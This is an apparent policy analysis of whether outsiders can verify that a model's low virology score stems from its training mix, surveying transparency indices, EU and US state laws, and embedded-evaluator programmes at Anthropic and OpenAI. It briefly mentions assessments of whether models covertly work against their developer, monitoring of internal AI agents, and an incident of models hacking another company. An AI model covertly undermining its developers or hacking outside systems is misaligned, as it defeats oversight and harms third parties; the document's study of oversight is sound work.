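Olmo 3 is the only model in the table for which an outsider could count the virology text in the training data. Ai2 also released its post-training data, including the reinforcement-learning tasks, which cover mathematics, code, following instructions and general chat. But Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute whose models are well behind the frontier, so its openness is more useful for studying how gaps arise than for reviewing the most dangerous models.

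A commercial developer can publish more about a model's training than GLM-5's developer did without releasing the data. Reflection AI published the shares of code, web pages and STEM text in Beam's pretraining and listed the fields covered by its practice tasks. Adding rows for practical biology and offensive security to that breakdown would have taken little extra work and made it much more useful to a reviewer.

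### Scoring transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), grades developers on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The index changed its questions between the two editions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

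Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which is part of the index, gave OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. OpenAI had cited a sentence in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The GPT-5.6 card repeats that sentence almost word for word, so it would presumably get the same score. Boilerplate that stays the same when the training changes can't help a reviewer tell one model's training from another's.

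Another standard, STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025), covers how developers report chemical and biological evaluations. Under it, a report should explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how the developer built and scored it, which version of the model was tested, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. The report should also compare the model with a baseline, such as human experts, and explain how the developer drew its conclusion from the results.

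A report that followed STREAM would help readers check two parts of the argument for a training gap: whether the test drew out the model's best performance and whether refusals lowered its score. It would give them little help in checking claims about training, because a developer could meet the standard in full, honestly report a low virology score, and attribute it to a focus on code without giving any figures about the training data.

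### European rules

The European Union has the most detailed legal requirements on training content. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, using a European Commission template that covers every stage of training. A developer reports the amount of text in one of three size bands, names the large public datasets it used, and lists the web domains that supplied the most content, which for a large company means the top 10% of domains. It must also disclose whether it used AI-generated data and name the models that generated it, if they are on the market.

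Readers can't work out a field's share of the training data from such a summary. The top size band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Beam and GLM-5. The list of web domains might show that a model trained on a site for biology preprints, but the developer doesn't have to state how many tokens came from that site or how often training repeated them. A publisher's website may hold papers on every science.

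The summary may be more useful for checking claims about distillation. If Moonshot named Anthropic's models in it as a source of synthetic data for Kimi K3, that would largely settle the allegation.

Developers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The form covers the training process, the amount and sources of the data, and a general description of the data's scope, such as its domains and languages. Developers give some of this information to companies that build products on the model, but they don't have to make it public.

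A developer could truthfully describe the scope as "web text, code, mathematics and science", so readers can't learn a field's share from the form alone either. However, the Act also lets the Commission request further information it needs to check compliance. If a developer relied on a low biology score in its risk assessment, the AI Office could presumably ask how many biology tokens were in the training data. Of the public bodies covered by these laws, it seems best placed to ask.

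The Code also requires developers to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that may pose systemic risks (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). This makes it harder for a developer to get a low score by testing half-heartedly, but an outside evaluator who gets the same low score still has to find out why.

### American state laws

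California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data online. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the types of data, the number of data points, and whether the developer used synthetic data. But developers can give the number of data points as a range and don't have to break it down by field. They also don't have to name the models that produced any synthetic data, which makes the law less useful for checking distillation than the EU template.

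California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and applies to developers of the largest models. The biggest companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't require developers to disclose what the model was trained on. They may also withhold trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

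SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This might deter a developer from inventing a training-related explanation for a model's low score. It is less likely to catch a developer who truthfully says the model was trained mainly on code and mathematics but omits that safety training caused the low score. That omission could be misleading, depending on the details, and the state would need the training records to find out.

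New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has broadly similar requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. It doesn't require a breakdown of training data either.

Illinois requires more checking. Charnock and colleagues quote two provisions of its SB 315 that require large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

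A compliance audit checks whether a developer does what the law and its own framework require. It may not examine whether an explanation for a test score is correct. If the developer promised in its framework to support any such explanation with training records, the auditor could check whether it kept that promise.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Detail about training content | Can a field's share be worked out? |
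|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | Size band, main sources, largest web domains, some synthetic-data sources | No |
| EU documentation form | AI Office, and in part companies using the model | Amount and general scope | No, unless the AI Office asks for more |
| California AB 2013 | Everyone | High-level summary of datasets, with sizes in ranges | No |
| California SB 53 | Mostly the public, with some reports to the state | None required | No |
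| New York RAISE Act | The public and the state | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public and an auditor | No breakdown by field | No |

The EU summary and AB 2013 mainly help copyright holders and users find out where data came from, so they emphasise its sources over its subjects. The other laws focus on how a company manages risk. A reviewer trying to confirm a domain gap needs facts that neither group of laws focuses on.

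### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now give outside evaluators access to material that the developers do not publish. Charnock and colleagues explain that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an interface, without seeing the developer's training systems. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's.

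METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did the first of these in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had hacked another company. The two groups could not query the model involved. Neither assessment was about training data.

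Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then made a broader pledge that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

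Anthropic says details such as "compute or training information" are too commercially sensitive to publish, and that it is giving evaluators deep access instead. This suggests METR, as an evaluator, can see at least some facts about training. But Anthropic doesn't specifically promise access to the pretraining mixture, and its pledge concerned alignment and safety commitments, not whether a model is weak in biology.

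Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which is much better qualified than METR to judge a biology score. But Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. So the people most likely to notice that a virology score needs explaining may not be able to see the records that would explain it.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations will take part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and "training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs.

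| Assessor | What it will study | Training records it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's attempts in training |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
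| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Model internals |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to letting an outsider see a training mixture. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". One of the team's questions is whether training rewards models for undermining human control. The data relevant to that question might include very little biology, and the quoted terms don't entitle Apollo to a count of tokens by field.

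METR could also use its access at OpenAI to investigate a domain gap. If it randomly sampled 1,000 of the model's training attempts and found none about biology, it could be about 95% confident that biology made up less than 0.3% of all the attempts. It could also run hazard tests on the checkpoints to see whether virology scores had risen along with coding scores. Both checks would take little effort once METR had the access, but they would go beyond the agreed subject and cover only one reinforcement-learning run.

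Transluce has narrower access, for a six-week pilot. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Publishing the refusals would be valuable in a review of a domain gap, because the public would learn if OpenAI refused to show a token count.

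### Limits on what evaluators can report

Even an evaluator who sees the training mixture may not be able to publish it. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can report information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model had trained on almost no virology, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to report it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

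Assessors have limited access to OpenAI's staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

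EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion. These restrictions matter for studying a domain gap as well as alignment, because talking to the engineers who built the training data might be the quickest way to find biology data labelled as something else.

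For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. A full training mixture would probably count as such information, and Anthropic might object to publishing even a single count for practical biology.

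METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Similar rights would let an evaluator confirm a training explanation without revealing the numbers, though readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

Gyges doubts that METR deserves that trust. He argues that it has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. The last point is the most serious for a domain gap, because a reviewer who can lose access can't easily insist on seeing a record. However, METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic.

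### The White House auditors

Companies also promised outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

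These auditors may not see training data. A company could meet a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators" in very different ways. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its Accord commitments. If the government accepts that, a company could comply without letting anyone check its training mixture against its biology score.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what information embedded evaluators should have, and OpenAI told NPR much the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. That rule would cover a training mixture without naming it. However, the three areas Charnock and colleagues would assess first are the monitoring of internal AI agents,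 the security controls on those agents, and alignment.

### What is missing

Developers would need to agree on what to count before they could routinely disclose token counts. One company might count only laboratory protocols and troubleshooting notes as practical biology, while another might include every paper with a methods section. Their figures could differ tenfold for the same data. If each company ran the same classifier on its own text, the counts would be comparable even if some labels were wrong.

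Reviewers also lack a baseline for judging such counts. METR now has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle learn how much biology text each uses. It would need both companies' permission to combine the figures, but could then publish them as a range without identifying either company.

The laws set no requirement for developers that attribute a model's low hazard score to how they trained it. Such a rule could be much narrower than a general duty to disclose training data. The developer would have to show a qualified outside evaluator the token counts, the practice tasks by field and the scores at successive checkpoints, and the evaluator would publish only whether these records supported the explanation. A developer that wanted to keep the records secret could withdraw the explanation, and regulators would then treat the low score as unexplained.
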